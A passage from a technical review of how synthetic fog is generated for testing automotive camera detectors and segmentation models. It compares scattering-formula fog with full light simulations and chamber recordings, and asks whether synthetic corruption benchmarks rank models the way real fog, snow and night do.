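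This omission should affect large and small objects differently. The formula discards light that would help to form a soft outline, so it should hide a large, nearby figure too much and over-predict failures. But it also leaves every edge sharp, so a distant pedestrian only a few pixels wide keeps detail that real fog would blur, and the formula should under-predict failures in that case.

### A full simulation of the light

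Cerema, which runs the PAVIN chamber, has built a simulator called SWEET that follows light through repeated scattering. It solves the radiative transfer equation, in which the light along a ray weakens through extinction and gains whatever the droplets scatter into it from other directions. Replacing that gain with a constant source q gives

L(x) = L₀·exp(−β·x) + (q/β)·(1 − exp(−β·x)).

This is the same scattering formula, with q/β as the airlight. The two methods therefore calculate the fading of direct light in the same way, and can differ only in how they model light from elsewhere.

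SWEET traces rays backwards from the camera. For each ray, it randomly picks the distance to the next droplet and the direction the ray takes after hitting it. If the ray meets a surface first, it reflects according to the surface's properties. The path ends at a light source or an absorbing material, and SWEET averages millions of these paths to form an image. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer from random samples.

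In 2023, Cerema researchers used SWEET to render a town street and a road outside town, by day and by night, at wavelengths of 450, 550 and 700 nm for blue, green and red. They then applied the formula to SWEET's clear images, using the same visibility (20 m for the street by day) and airlight. They also rendered the street in Mitsuba, a separately developed program that traces light in a similar way, and its images closely matched SWEET's. The differences between SWEET and the formula are therefore unlikely to come from a programming quirk in SWEET.

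Those differences were large. By day, the formula made the images much brighter and left almost no contrast. Outside town, the car ahead, some trees and a viaduct were still visible in SWEET's fog but vanished in the formula's. The formula also made the space under the viaduct brighter than SWEET did. In the town street, however, two pedestrians disappeared in SWEET's fog but remained partly visible in the formula's. If SWEET's fog is accurate, a detector tested on the formula's images would miss the car more often than it would in real fog, and the pedestrians less often.

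The excess brightness, and with it much of the lost contrast, may again come from a bad setting. The researchers set the daylight to the radiance of the sun and used the same value for the formula's airlight, but fog seen from inside is far dimmer than the sun's disc. The airlight setting cannot explain the missing blur, because the formula produces no blur at any value. In photographs of the French A75 motorway in fog, the brightness rises gradually at the edge of a road marking. SWEET produces a similar slope at the edge of a kerb, while the formula produces an abrupt step.

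The motorway and the virtual street are different scenes, though, and SWEET's surfaces had no texture. The researchers also didn't run a detector on the images. *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator* (2024) compares the program with other simulators up to an optical depth of 20, enough for the thickest road fog, but leaves validation against chamber measurements for later. The largest disagreements with Mitsuba involved point sources of light, which matters for scenes with lamps. SWEET's random sampling also makes its images grainy, and a detector might respond to the grain as it would to fog or camera noise.

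### Headlamps and street lamps

The formula performs worse at night. In SWEET's night scenes, lamps keep most of their brightness and have halos. The formula almost erases the lamps, produces no halos and makes the whole image too dark. Geiger, Liemert and colleagues (2023), in *Single scattering models for radiative transfer of isotropic and cone-shaped light sources*, note that the assumption of constant airlight holds only for daytime fog. They derived a faster way to compute the glow around a lamp by counting only light that scatters once. Their method closely matches a full simulation for directions near the lamp and for thin fog. It takes seconds, whereas the full simulation ran for several days on graphics processors.

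Leaving out the glow from headlights should make synthetic fog too easy. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* describes a chamber test with an oncoming car on high beam and visibility of 50–60 m. Once the grey test targets entered the car's glow, about 15 m from the camera, the contrast between them quickly vanished. Under the formula, 44% of the direct light still reaches the camera from that distance, and with an ordinary airlight the targets would be easy to tell apart. A synthetic test would therefore wrongly count a pedestrian beside the oncoming car as visible.

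In the same chamber tests, contrast fell by similar amounts, within the error bars, at both droplet settings, which suggests that droplet size is less important. The formula's good fit to the targets' brightness is also weaker support than it might seem, because the fitted version had four adjustable quantities. These included a separate extinction coefficient for the airlight, while ordinary fog software uses one coefficient for everything.

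Headlamp light also crosses the fog twice, once on the way to the pedestrian and once on the way back. Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, include both paths in their calculation. For a pedestrian 20 m ahead in fog with a MOR of 50 m, the formula applied to a clear night photograph keeps 30% of the pedestrian's light. Counting both paths leaves only 9%, plus any scattered light that still completes the trip, so the formula should under-predict here too.

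Cassanelli and colleagues tested the effect of lighting in a small chamber, with a camera 1 m from a black-and-white target. They moved a lamp around the target in 5° steps, from the camera's line of sight to 85° away from it, while a laser measured the MOR. The angle of the light could substantially change how visible the target was, so at night both the MOR and the lamps have to match.

### Patchy fog

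*Generation of Synthetic Non-Homogeneous Fog by Discretized Radiative Transfer Equation* (2025) points out that most fog software uses a single β for the whole image. In uniform fog, 14% of the light from pedestrians at an optical depth of 2 gets through. If the fog is patchy, with half of the pedestrians at an optical depth of 1 and half at 3, the average is still 2, but 37% of the light gets through from the first half and 5% from the second. How much this affects a detector depends on how close the detector is to failing.

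A detector that needs 10% of the light will find everyone in the uniform fog but miss half of them in the patchy fog, so uniform fog under-predicts its misses. A detector that needs 20% will miss everyone in the uniform fog but only half in the patchy fog, so uniform fog over-predicts its misses. If a tester thickens uniform fog step by step, the misses will rise more suddenly than they would in patchy fog.

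Some newer tools include this. *Fog-FWL* (2026) simulates LiDAR in drifting plumes of fog and follows light through repeated scattering. But *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, still applies the simple formula to each camera pixel, at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

### Noise that fades with the picture

Every photograph contains sensor noise, small random errors in the brightness of each pixel. *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking* (2016) models this noise as two parts, one that grows with the amount of light and one that the electronics add at any light level. Daytime fog reduces contrast without darkening the image, so the noise remains while the brightness differences it can hide get smaller. Xie and colleagues found that, after contrast stretching, noise was more visible in the foggier parts of a real photograph.

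The formula doesn't reproduce this, because it starts from a finished photograph and fades the noise together with the scene. If two patches differ by 76 brightness levels, with noise of about 2 levels, and 6% of the light gets through, the difference shrinks to 4.6 levels. The formula also shrinks the noise to 0.12 levels, so the difference is still 38 times the noise. In a real camera, the noise would stay near 2 levels, and the difference would be only a little over twice as large. Rounding the synthetic image to whole brightness levels narrows this gap somewhat. The formula should therefore under-predict failures, mainly for distant objects and in thick fog.

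### Errors in the depth map

The formula also needs a distance for every pixel, and mistakes in those distances can push the error either way. With a MOR of 50 m, placing a pedestrian 5 m too far away removes 26% of the light that should have got through, while placing them 5 m too close adds 35%. The effect of mistakes at outlines is harder to judge. If the depth map gives a strip of background the pedestrian's distance, the fog leaves a clear fringe around the figure, which could help a detector or confuse it.

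*FogDrive* avoids this by taking exact distances from a virtual world. Software working on real photographs has to estimate them. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) adds a second depth model because filling in sparse LiDAR distances fails in places. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) uses a much cruder substitute, a smooth gradient from 160 m at the top of the image to zero at the bottom.

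With that gradient, a pedestrian 10 m ahead whose head is halfway up the image has a head 80 m away and feet perhaps 40 m away. The fog lets through 5% of the light from the head and 22% from the feet, when the right figure for both is 69%. Such a test would greatly over-predict misses of nearby people. (The fog is also thicker than intended. The coefficient of 0.0375 per metre gives a MOR of 80 m, not the stated 100 m.)

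### SynFog and its glass chamber

Xie and colleagues built SynFog to include several of the missing effects at once. They generated 500 virtual road scenes and traced light through the fog, with and without street lamps and vehicle lights. They then passed the result through a camera model that included the lens, sensor noise and image processing. The sensor's properties came from measurements of a mobile phone.

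To check the method, Xie and colleagues built a glass chamber 1.5 m long, 0.5 m wide and 0.5 m high, lined it with black cloth and mounted light bars on both sides of the front. An atomiser filled the chamber with water mist, which fans spread evenly, and a laser measured β. As the fog cleared, the phone photographed a colour chart once a second. They then reproduced each photograph in a virtual copy of the chamber, using the measured β.

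As the fog thickened, the simulated red, green and blue values followed the same trend as the real ones across the chart's 24 patches, but the formula's values did not. This is fair evidence that the full simulation gets colours right under lamps. However, a dark box lit from the front is about the worst case for a formula that assumes even daylight, so the result doesn't show how far off the formula is on an overcast road. A colour chart also can't show whether a perception system would miss pedestrians.

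Xie and colleagues also tested the value of realism in training. They trained defogging models, which try to restore a clear image from a foggy one, and ran them on real fog images from STF and from Foggy Zurich, a set of street images. A ready-made object detector then searched the restored images. Its mAP was:

| Defogging model | Training images | Foggy Zurich | STF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECR-Net | SynFog without sensor noise | 69.5 | 54.7 |
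| AECR-Net | SynFog | 71.5 | 55.5 |
| DehazeFormer | SynFog scenes with formula fog | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| DehazeFormer | Foggy Cityscapes | 67.9 | 54.9 |
| DehazeFormer | SynFog | 69.7 | 55.3 |

Simulating sensor noise raised the score by 2.0 points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other. Replacing the full simulation with the formula lowered the score by 10 points on Foggy Zurich but didn't lower it on STF. The formula alone can't explain the 10-point drop, because Foggy Cityscapes applies the same formula to real photographs and scored within 2 points of SynFog. Foggy Cityscapes also has more than six times as many training images, which may have helped.

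These figures concern defogging and training, so they are only indirect evidence of whether SynFog predicts failures. To test that directly, a tester would have to run an unchanged detector on SynFog images and on real images with the same MOR, then compare its misses.

### The curve a simulator has to match

Chamber recordings with several measured visibilities offer a stricter check than a single score. MuFoRa, the Ingolstadt dataset of Fadl and colleagues, covers clearing fog up to a visibility of 100 m and rain at five rates from 20 to 100 mm/h. The confidence scores for the pedestrian dummy depend on both distance and weather. The direct light in this table follows from the distance and the visibility:

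| Weather | Distance | Direct light | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 100% | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 55% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 37% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 5% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | – | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | – | not detected | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | – | not detected | 0.87 |

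At 10 m, cutting the direct light from 37% to 5% lowered YOLO11x's confidence by only 0.06. Synthetic fog that made it miss the dummy at that distance would clearly over-predict failures. The dummy's size in the image seems to matter at least as much as the fog, since YOLO11x's confidence was lower at 50 m in dry air than at 10 m in the thickest fog. A simulator therefore has to match results across both distance and visibility. Fadl and colleagues discarded detections with a confidence below 0.5, so their data show where a detector fell below that threshold but not how its confidence changed after that.

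A much longer chamber, at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, measures 200 m by 15 m. Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues, in *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used it to test software that estimates the distance of every pixel. They recorded steady fog with visibilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 m, then clearing fog at 100, 150 and 200 m, and took the true distances from a precise laser scan. By day, the mean absolute errors in metres were:

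| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour camera | 13.1 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Two colour cameras (stereo) | 5.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| LiDAR, filled in with a colour camera | 2.8 | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Two gated cameras | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 |

A gated camera sends out a laser flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which excludes most of the light that nearer droplets reflect.

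The fog column averages over all seven visibilities, which hides large differences in how each method's error changes with visibility. Walz and colleagues found that the stereo methods barely got worse until visibility became extremely low, when their errors jumped. The LiDAR method deteriorated even in light fog, because it registered reflections from droplets as objects. Adding colour cameras to the gated pair worked well at visibilities above 40 m and much less well below that. A valid simulator would have to put each method's turning point at the right visibility, since it could match the fog average by luck.

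Synthetic fog sometimes gives a curve that looks quite different. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, about a third of the total loss in mAP came in the first step, from clear air to a β of 0.05. If β is per metre, that step goes from clear air to a MOR of 60 m and skips all thinner fog, so the drop doesn't show that the detector fails as soon as any fog appears. The next step of 0.05 only lowers the MOR from 60 m to 30 m. Equal steps in β squeeze most road fog into the start of the curve, so real and synthetic results need the same horizontal axis before their shapes can be compared.

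As fog thickens, misses of a pedestrian at a fixed distance should stay near their clear-weather level at first, then rise steeply, and level off when the detector finds almost nobody. For a pedestrian 20 m away, the direct light reaching the camera falls from 74% of its clear-air value at an MOR of 200 m to 47% at 80 m, 22% at 40 m and 5% at 20 m. The MOR at which misses rise steeply depends on the detector, and a wrong airlight or missing noise in the simulation would shift it. A simulator could therefore agree with the chamber at MORs of 80 m and 10 m and still be badly wrong at 30 m.

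## Ranking segmentation models with synthetic and real weather

Synthetic weather that mispredicts the number of failures can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this for segmentation models in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They scored models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear-weather street images, on both synthetically degraded Cityscapes images and ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night.

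The two scores were positively correlated across the models. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing models, and that researchers therefore "do not need to go into the wild" for such images. Their figures support this fairly well for snow but hardly at all for fog.

### How Common Corruptions draws weather

The synthetic images came from Common Corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich created to test image classifiers, models that name the main object in a photograph. They described it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). The 15 corruptions cover noise, blur, digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression, and a weather group of snow, frost, fog and brightness. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues adapted the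 code to images of any size and applied it to the Cityscapes validation images to create Cityscapes-C.

The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing random clouds and landscapes. It gives the corners of a square random values, fills in the points between them with averages plus a random amount, and repeats this on progressively smaller squares with smaller random amounts. The software lays a new cloud pattern over each photograph.

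The overlay does not vary with distance, so changing its strength only changes the one distance at which it matches the scattering model. Suppose it leaves about 30% of the contrast everywhere in the image. Under the model, fog with a MOR of 150 m leaves 30% of the direct light from a pedestrian 60 m away, but 82% from one at 10 m and 5% from one at 150 m. The overlay therefore hides the nearest pedestrian far too much and the farthest one far too little.

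For frost, the software picks a photograph of ice crystals at random and blends it into the image, as if the windscreen had frozen. For snow, it scatters random specks, smears them into streaks and adds them to a slightly whitened copy of the image, but it puts no snow on the road or parked cars. Agnihotri and colleagues compared the brightness corruption with ACDC's night images, which is an odd choice because the corruption makes images lighter.

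None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain, although rain makes up a quarter of ACDC. The comparison therefore can't show whether synthetic rain ranks models correctly.

Agnihotri and colleagues used only strength 3, because earlier work had found strength 1 too weak and strength 5 too strong. The strengths have no physical units and nobody measured the visibility in ACDC's fog, so they could not match the synthetic severity to the real severity. They acknowledge that other strengths would be worth testing. A very low strength would reproduce the clear-weather ranking, and a very high strength would make all the models fail.

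### The correlations

The Pearson correlation measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Here each point is a model, with its synthetic mIoU on one axis and its real mIoU on the other. The first three columns below come from Agnihotri and colleagues, and the last two are estimates based on their figures:

| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs of models in the same order |
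|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The intervals depend on the number of models, n. Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part that extracts features from an image) for Cityscapes. They ran some of these at two image sizes and don't give the number of points in their plots, so 26 is the best available count. The standard method converts the correlation r to z = artanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the results back. For fog, z is 0.364 and the margin is 0.409, giving a range of −0.04 to 0.65. The data are therefore compatible with synthetic fog ranking models anywhere from no better than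 chance to moderately well.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the models aren't independent. Six of the 26 are different sizes of SegFormer, and five are different sizes of InternImage. If the 26 models provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, the interval for fog runs from −0.36 to 0.80.

The last column converts each correlation, r, into the chance that two randomly chosen models come out in the same order on both tests. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. It is about 61% for synthetic fog and about 83% for synthetic snow, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The synthetic snow results would therefore be useful to a buyer drawing up a shortlist.

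The headline correlation of 0.759 reflects more than weather, because 11 of the 15 corruptions in the average are noise, blur and digital faults, and the ACDC score includes night. It mainly shows that models that handle many kinds of image damage also tend to handle ACDC's mixture of bad weather and darkness. The correlation was slightly higher when Agnihotri and colleagues replaced the average with each model's worst result on any of the 15 corruptions. It was similar with other scores, at 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels.

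Surprisingly, frost predicts the ranking in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may change images in moderately similar ways. Frost may also lower the models' scores more and so spread them further apart. If synthetic fog at strength 3 barely lowers most models' scores, small accidental differences will decide their order. The result could also be luck, because 15 corruptions and four real conditions give 60 possible pairings, some of which will look good by chance, and the intervals for frost and fog overlap widely.

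*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, repeats the comparison and again finds a strong correlation for the average and for snow, and a weak one for fog and brightness. It isn't an independent check, since the team and both test sets are the same. It also describes each figure as a correlation with performance on ACDC, without naming a condition. If the real score was an average over fog, rain, snow and night, the snow result compares synthetic snow with that average, not with real snow. Agnihotri and colleagues do label the real score as snow, so this may only be loose wording.

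### The same order at very different levels

The table above cannot show over-prediction or under-prediction, because synthetic scores could all be twice as high as the real ones and still correlate perfectly with them.

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. The 26 range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and almost any test would separate those two. A company is more likely to be choosing among several good modern models. If its shortlist covers only half the spread of synthetic scores in the full set, and the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation of 0.759 falls to about 0.50, and synthetic snow's 0.867 falls to about 0.66.

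### Models that are better everywhere

A model that segments clear images well will probably also do better than its rivals in fog, snow or darkness. That alone would produce a correlation between any two weather tests, even if the synthetic weather looked nothing like the real thing. Here is an invented example with five models, scored by mIoU:

| Model | Clear images | Synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic fog, compared with expected | Real fog, compared with expected |
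|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 42 | 28 | +2 | −2 |
| Q | 65 | 43 | 37 | −2 | +2 |
| R | 70 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 75 | 53 | 47 | −2 | +2 |
| T | 80 | 62 | 48 | +2 | −2 |

The synthetic test ranks all five models in the same order as real fog does, and its scores correlate with those in real fog at 0.88, higher than any correlation Agnihotri and colleagues found. But scores on the clear images give the same order and correlate with those in real fog at 0.97, so adding synthetic fog made the test less predictive.

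The last two columns show how far each model's fog scores differ from what its clear score predicts. Synthetic fog lowers these models' scores by 20 points on average and real fog by 30, so a model with a clear score of 60 should get 40 in synthetic fog and 30 in real fog. Model P gets 42 and 28, which is better than expected in synthetic fog and worse in real fog. Every other model that departs from the expected scores also does so in opposite directions, and the correlation between the two columns is −1. A team that used this synthetic fog to look for models with special resistance to fog would therefore pick the ones that do worse than expected in real fog.

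Michaelis and colleagues' results for object detectors show how strongly clear-weather quality can affect scores on corrupted images. They tested nine detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and averaged the corrupted scores over all 15 corruptions and five strengths. The clear scores ranged from 35.6 to 50.6, but every detector lost between 17.6 and 20.5 points, so clear and corrupted scores correlate at 0.97. The correlation falls to 0.85 without Hybrid Task Cascade, which is much stronger than the other detectors. Even so, the clear score predicts a corrupted score about as well as synthetic snow predicts real snow in the segmentation study.

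Hendrycks and Dietterich saw the problem when they introduced the corruptions. The error on clear images fell from 43.5% with AlexNet, an early neural network for image classification, to 23.9% with the later ResNet-50. The error on corrupted images, measured relative to AlexNet's, fell from 100 to 76.7. But when they counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet, and if anything slightly less so.

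Agnihotri and colleagues do not report how well clear Cityscapes scores predict ACDC scores, the comparison most needed to support their conclusion. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* does report that clear scores and corruption scores are correlated, especially for detectors, so clear-weather performance probably accounts for part of the correlation between corruption scores and ACDC scores too.

The usefulness of synthetic snow depends heavily on how much clear-weather scores account for. If clear scores have the same correlation c with both synthetic and real snow scores, the correlation between the two snow scores after controlling for clear scores is (0.867 − c²)/(1 − c²). When c is 0.8, this is 0.63, and synthetic snow is clearly useful. It falls to 0.30 when c is 0.9 and to nearly zero when c is 0.93.

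By the same reasoning, the low correlation for fog is surprising. Differences in the models' general quality should raise every correlation, so synthetic fog should predict the ranking in real fog reasonably well even if it is unrealistic. Perhaps real fog causes errors that synthetic fog does not, such as DeepLabv2's mislabelling of sky and buildings in ACDC, and these errors change the ranking regardless of how well the models perform in clear weather.

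### Subtracting the clear-weather advantage

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They start with two hypothetical classifiers. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on a harder one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the harder test, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

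To compare such models fairly, Taori and colleagues plot the accuracy on the harder test against the accuracy on the standard one for many ordinary models, and fit a line. The line gives the accuracy β(x) that a model with standard accuracy x should reach on the harder test. What they call effective robustness is the distance of a model f above or below that line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ the accuracy on the harder one. The last two columns of the invented table are effective robustness with a simple straight line.

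Subtracting a model's score in fog from its clear-weather score is not enough to measure its resistance to fog. Suppose real fog halves every model's score, so that one model falls from 60 to 30 and another from 80 to 40. The better model loses more points and appears more fragile, though both follow the trend exactly. If synthetic fog also removes a fixed share of every score, the drops in real and synthetic fog will correlate perfectly, but the correlation will give no information about resistance to fog.

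Taori and colleagues applied their measure to 204 classifiers trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of the harder tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test images. Ordinary models' accuracy on the original test predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among models with special training or more data, the correlation between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted effective robustness better than the average of all corruptions, but none was a consistent predictor across the natural test sets.

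None of those test sets consists of bad weather, so the figure of 0.24 may not apply to fog or snow. Weather corruptions might predict performance in real bad weather better than they predict performance on a new set of ordinary photographs. But the result shows that synthetic tests that seem to rank models well can add little predictive information once clear-weather accuracy is accounted for.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) got a more favourable result with 21 classifiers in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. The classifiers' drops in accuracy on ImageNet-C, the original Common Corruptions images, correlated with their drops on five natural test sets at 0.57 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.70. The correlation was highest for ImageNetV2, for which Taori and colleagues found 0.24.

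The choice of measure probably explains much of this difference. Both of a model's drops are calculated from its clear accuracy, so differences in clear accuracy between models can make the drops correlate. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that their models had similar clear accuracy, but the set includes ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose clear error rates differ by about six percentage points in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

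Laugros and colleagues also found that the choice of corruptions matters. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, based on whether training a model on one corruption also protected it against another. Performance drops correlated at 0.67 on average for corruptions in the same category, but only 0.10 for those in different categories. Six corruptions drawn from two categories predicted results on the natural test sets with a mean correlation of 0.67. Using one corruption from each of the six categories raised this to 0.72, and using three from each raised it to 0.75. A broad mixture seems to suit a broad test such as the whole of ACDC, which may be why the average of all 15 corruptions predicts ACDC results better than synthetic fog predicts results in real fog. The mixture may not be the best guide to a particular kind of weather.

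Applying effective robustness to the segmentation study requires no new recordings. A tester could add Common Corruptions fog to ACDC's labelled normal-condition images and compare each model's score on them with its score on the real fog images of the same streets, using the clear images as the baseline for both. This would also remove the differences in streets and camera between Cityscapes and ACDC. Currently, a model can rank higher on ACDC just because it handles images from an unfamiliar camera better.

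### Object detectors and crowd counters

Michaelis and colleagues claimed in 2019 that better performance on their synthetic benchmark went with better performance in real rain, snow and fog. Their evidence for fog came from Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is also synthetic, though computed using scene depth. The result therefore shows that better performance on one kind of synthetic fog went with better performance on another. For rain and snow, they used real recordings from BDD100k, a large set of American driving videos, and trained a detector only on the clear-weather recordings.

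That comparison tested whether it helps to repaint training images in the style of random paintings, so that a detector relies less on texture. Michaelis and colleagues trained three versions of a detector, using ordinary images, repainted images, or both. Ranking three versions is weak evidence about ranking detectors in general, because two random orders of three items agree one time in six.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests far more detectors, 61, but only on synthetic images. It includes a second set of corruptions, 3D Common Corruptions, which takes depth into account. Averaged over all corruptions, the detectors rank in nearly the same order on both sets. However, they failed almost completely in the depth-aware fog, unlike under most of the other corruptions. So two synthetic benchmarks can produce similar average rankings but very different estimates of how dangerous fog is. Without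 real fog images for comparison, these results can't show which estimate is more accurate.

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 models that count the people in a photograph, using 23 synthetic corruptions. They adjusted the rain and snow until selected statistics, such as the contrast and colour saturation of rainy images, fell within the range of real-weather photographs. Even so, they warn that the rankings may not hold in real weather, because synthetic images may give some models an advantage, and they leave testing this to later work.

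Their results also show that clear-weather accuracy was better at identifying the worst model than the best. The worst model on clear images was also the worst on degraded ones in all four datasets, but in three of the four, the model that performed best on clear images did not perform best on degraded ones. Clear and degraded accuracy can therefore be highly correlated because weak models stay weak, even when the top model on clear images is the wrong one to buy.

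## Fog added to road images against fog on real roads

The fog in Common Corruptions ignores distance, so its poor record doesn't show whether fog from the scattering model does better. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used that model to add fog to Cityscapes images. Later studies of fog on roads have relied heavily on the resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes.

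Cityscapes photographs come in stereo pairs, and comparing the two pictures gives the distances for the formula, but with large gaps and large errors. To fix these, Sakaridis and colleagues divided each photograph into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and treated each patch as flat, fitting a plane to its reliable distances. Where a patch had too few reliable distances, they used the plane of a similar patch nearby. They then computed each pixel's transmission and smoothed it along the edges in the photograph. The fog comes in five densities, with MORs of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m.

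Most Cityscapes photographs show a clear sky, and Sakaridis and colleagues admit that fog drawn over sharp shadows doesn't look much like real fog. For a refined version of the dataset, they kept only overcast photographs in which the software had taken the airlight from a pixel of actual sky. Of the 3,475 finely labelled photographs, 550 met both conditions. Tests on the unfiltered images partly measure how a model performs when sunshine and fog appear together.

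The smoothing was also flawed because it copied texture from the photograph into the fog, as Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*. A dark stripe on the road, for example, could get thicker or thinner fog than the asphalt around it. Their improved version also follows the outlines that annotators drew around objects. This is sensible for training but slightly awkward for testing, because the fog now tends to change at the borders a segmentation model has to find.

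### Training on synthetic fog for real fog in Zurich

Sakaridis and colleagues made Foggy Cityscapes mainly for training. To test it, they collected Foggy Driving, 101 photographs of real fog, about half taken with a phone around Zurich and half found on the web. They fine-tuned (continued training) Dilation10, a segmentation model trained on clear Cityscapes images, on 498 Foggy Cityscapes images with a MOR of 300 m. Its mIoU on Foggy Driving rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. When the fog was added to the same photographs using more crudely repaired distances, fine-tuning gave only 36.2%, so the method of adding fog made some difference.

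The gains in object detection were less consistent across classes. Fine-tuning on the thinnest fog raised the average precision of the detector Fast R-CNN from 30.5 to 35.3 for cars but left it at 10.3 for people.

Dai and colleagues later recorded Foggy Zurich, 3,808 images from a camera behind a car's windscreen, and labelled 40 of them with dense fog. They fine-tuned the segmentation model RefineNet in several ways and tested it on these 40 images, on the 21 densest images of Foggy Driving, and on all of Foggy Driving. The mIoU was:

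| Training beyond clear Cityscapes | Foggy Zurich, dense | Foggy Driving, dense | Foggy Driving, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 35.8 | 44.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 35.7 | 35.9 | 46.3 |
| Improved synthetic fog | 36.3 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Real light fog | 38.9 | 36.6 | 46.0 |
| Improved synthetic fog, then that and real light fog | 42.9 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Full method | 46.8 | 43.0 | 49.8 |

The real fog images used in training had no human labels, so a model labelled them, which works tolerably in light fog. The full method moves through three fog densities and uses software to thicken the fog in the real images.

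Training on synthetic fog alone gained 2 points on Foggy Driving as a whole but almost nothing on its densest images. Dai and colleagues argue that synthetic and real fog differ more as the fog thickens. Their result fits that argument, but the synthetic fog was also thin, with a MOR of 300 m. Training on fog that leaves 61% of the direct light from a pedestrian 50 m away may not prepare a model well for fog that leaves 10%, even if both are simulated perfectly.

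Training on real light fog alone improved results on the Zurich images more than training on synthetic fog did, though part of that advantage may come from the training and test images sharing a camera and a city. Neither test set is much use for judging how well a model recognises pedestrians in dense fog. The 40 labelled images from Foggy Zurich, for example, contain only 27 people.

### One detector in synthetic fog and in real fog

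To test whether synthetic fog predicts failures in real fog, a tester needs to score the same unchanged model in both. Published scores allow this comparison for a few detectors.

Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, ran the detector YOLOv11 on Foggy Cityscapes and on ACDC's fog images. They chose the synthetic fog with a MOR of 300 m because it looked similar to the fog in ACDC. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions*, tested YOLOv3 on VOC photographs with formula fog and on RTTS, a set of 4,322 photographs of real haze and fog. *ERUP-YOLO* (2024) gives scores on the same kinds of images for a YOLOv3 that had synthetic fog in its training. The mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100, was:

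| Detector | Clear images | Synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic score compared with real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 25.6 (Cityscapes) | 23.0 (MOR 300 m) | 37.3 (ACDC, MOR not measured) | 14 points lower |
| YOLOv3, trained on clear images | 70.1 (VOC) | 31.1 (MOR unknown) | 28.8 (RTTS, MOR not measured) | 2 points higher |
| YOLOv3, trained on synthetic fog | 64.1 (VOC) | 63.4 (MOR unknown) | 30.8 (RTTS, MOR not measured) | 33 points higher |

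Taken at face value, the error predicted from synthetic fog is too high in the first row, about right in the second and far too low in the third.

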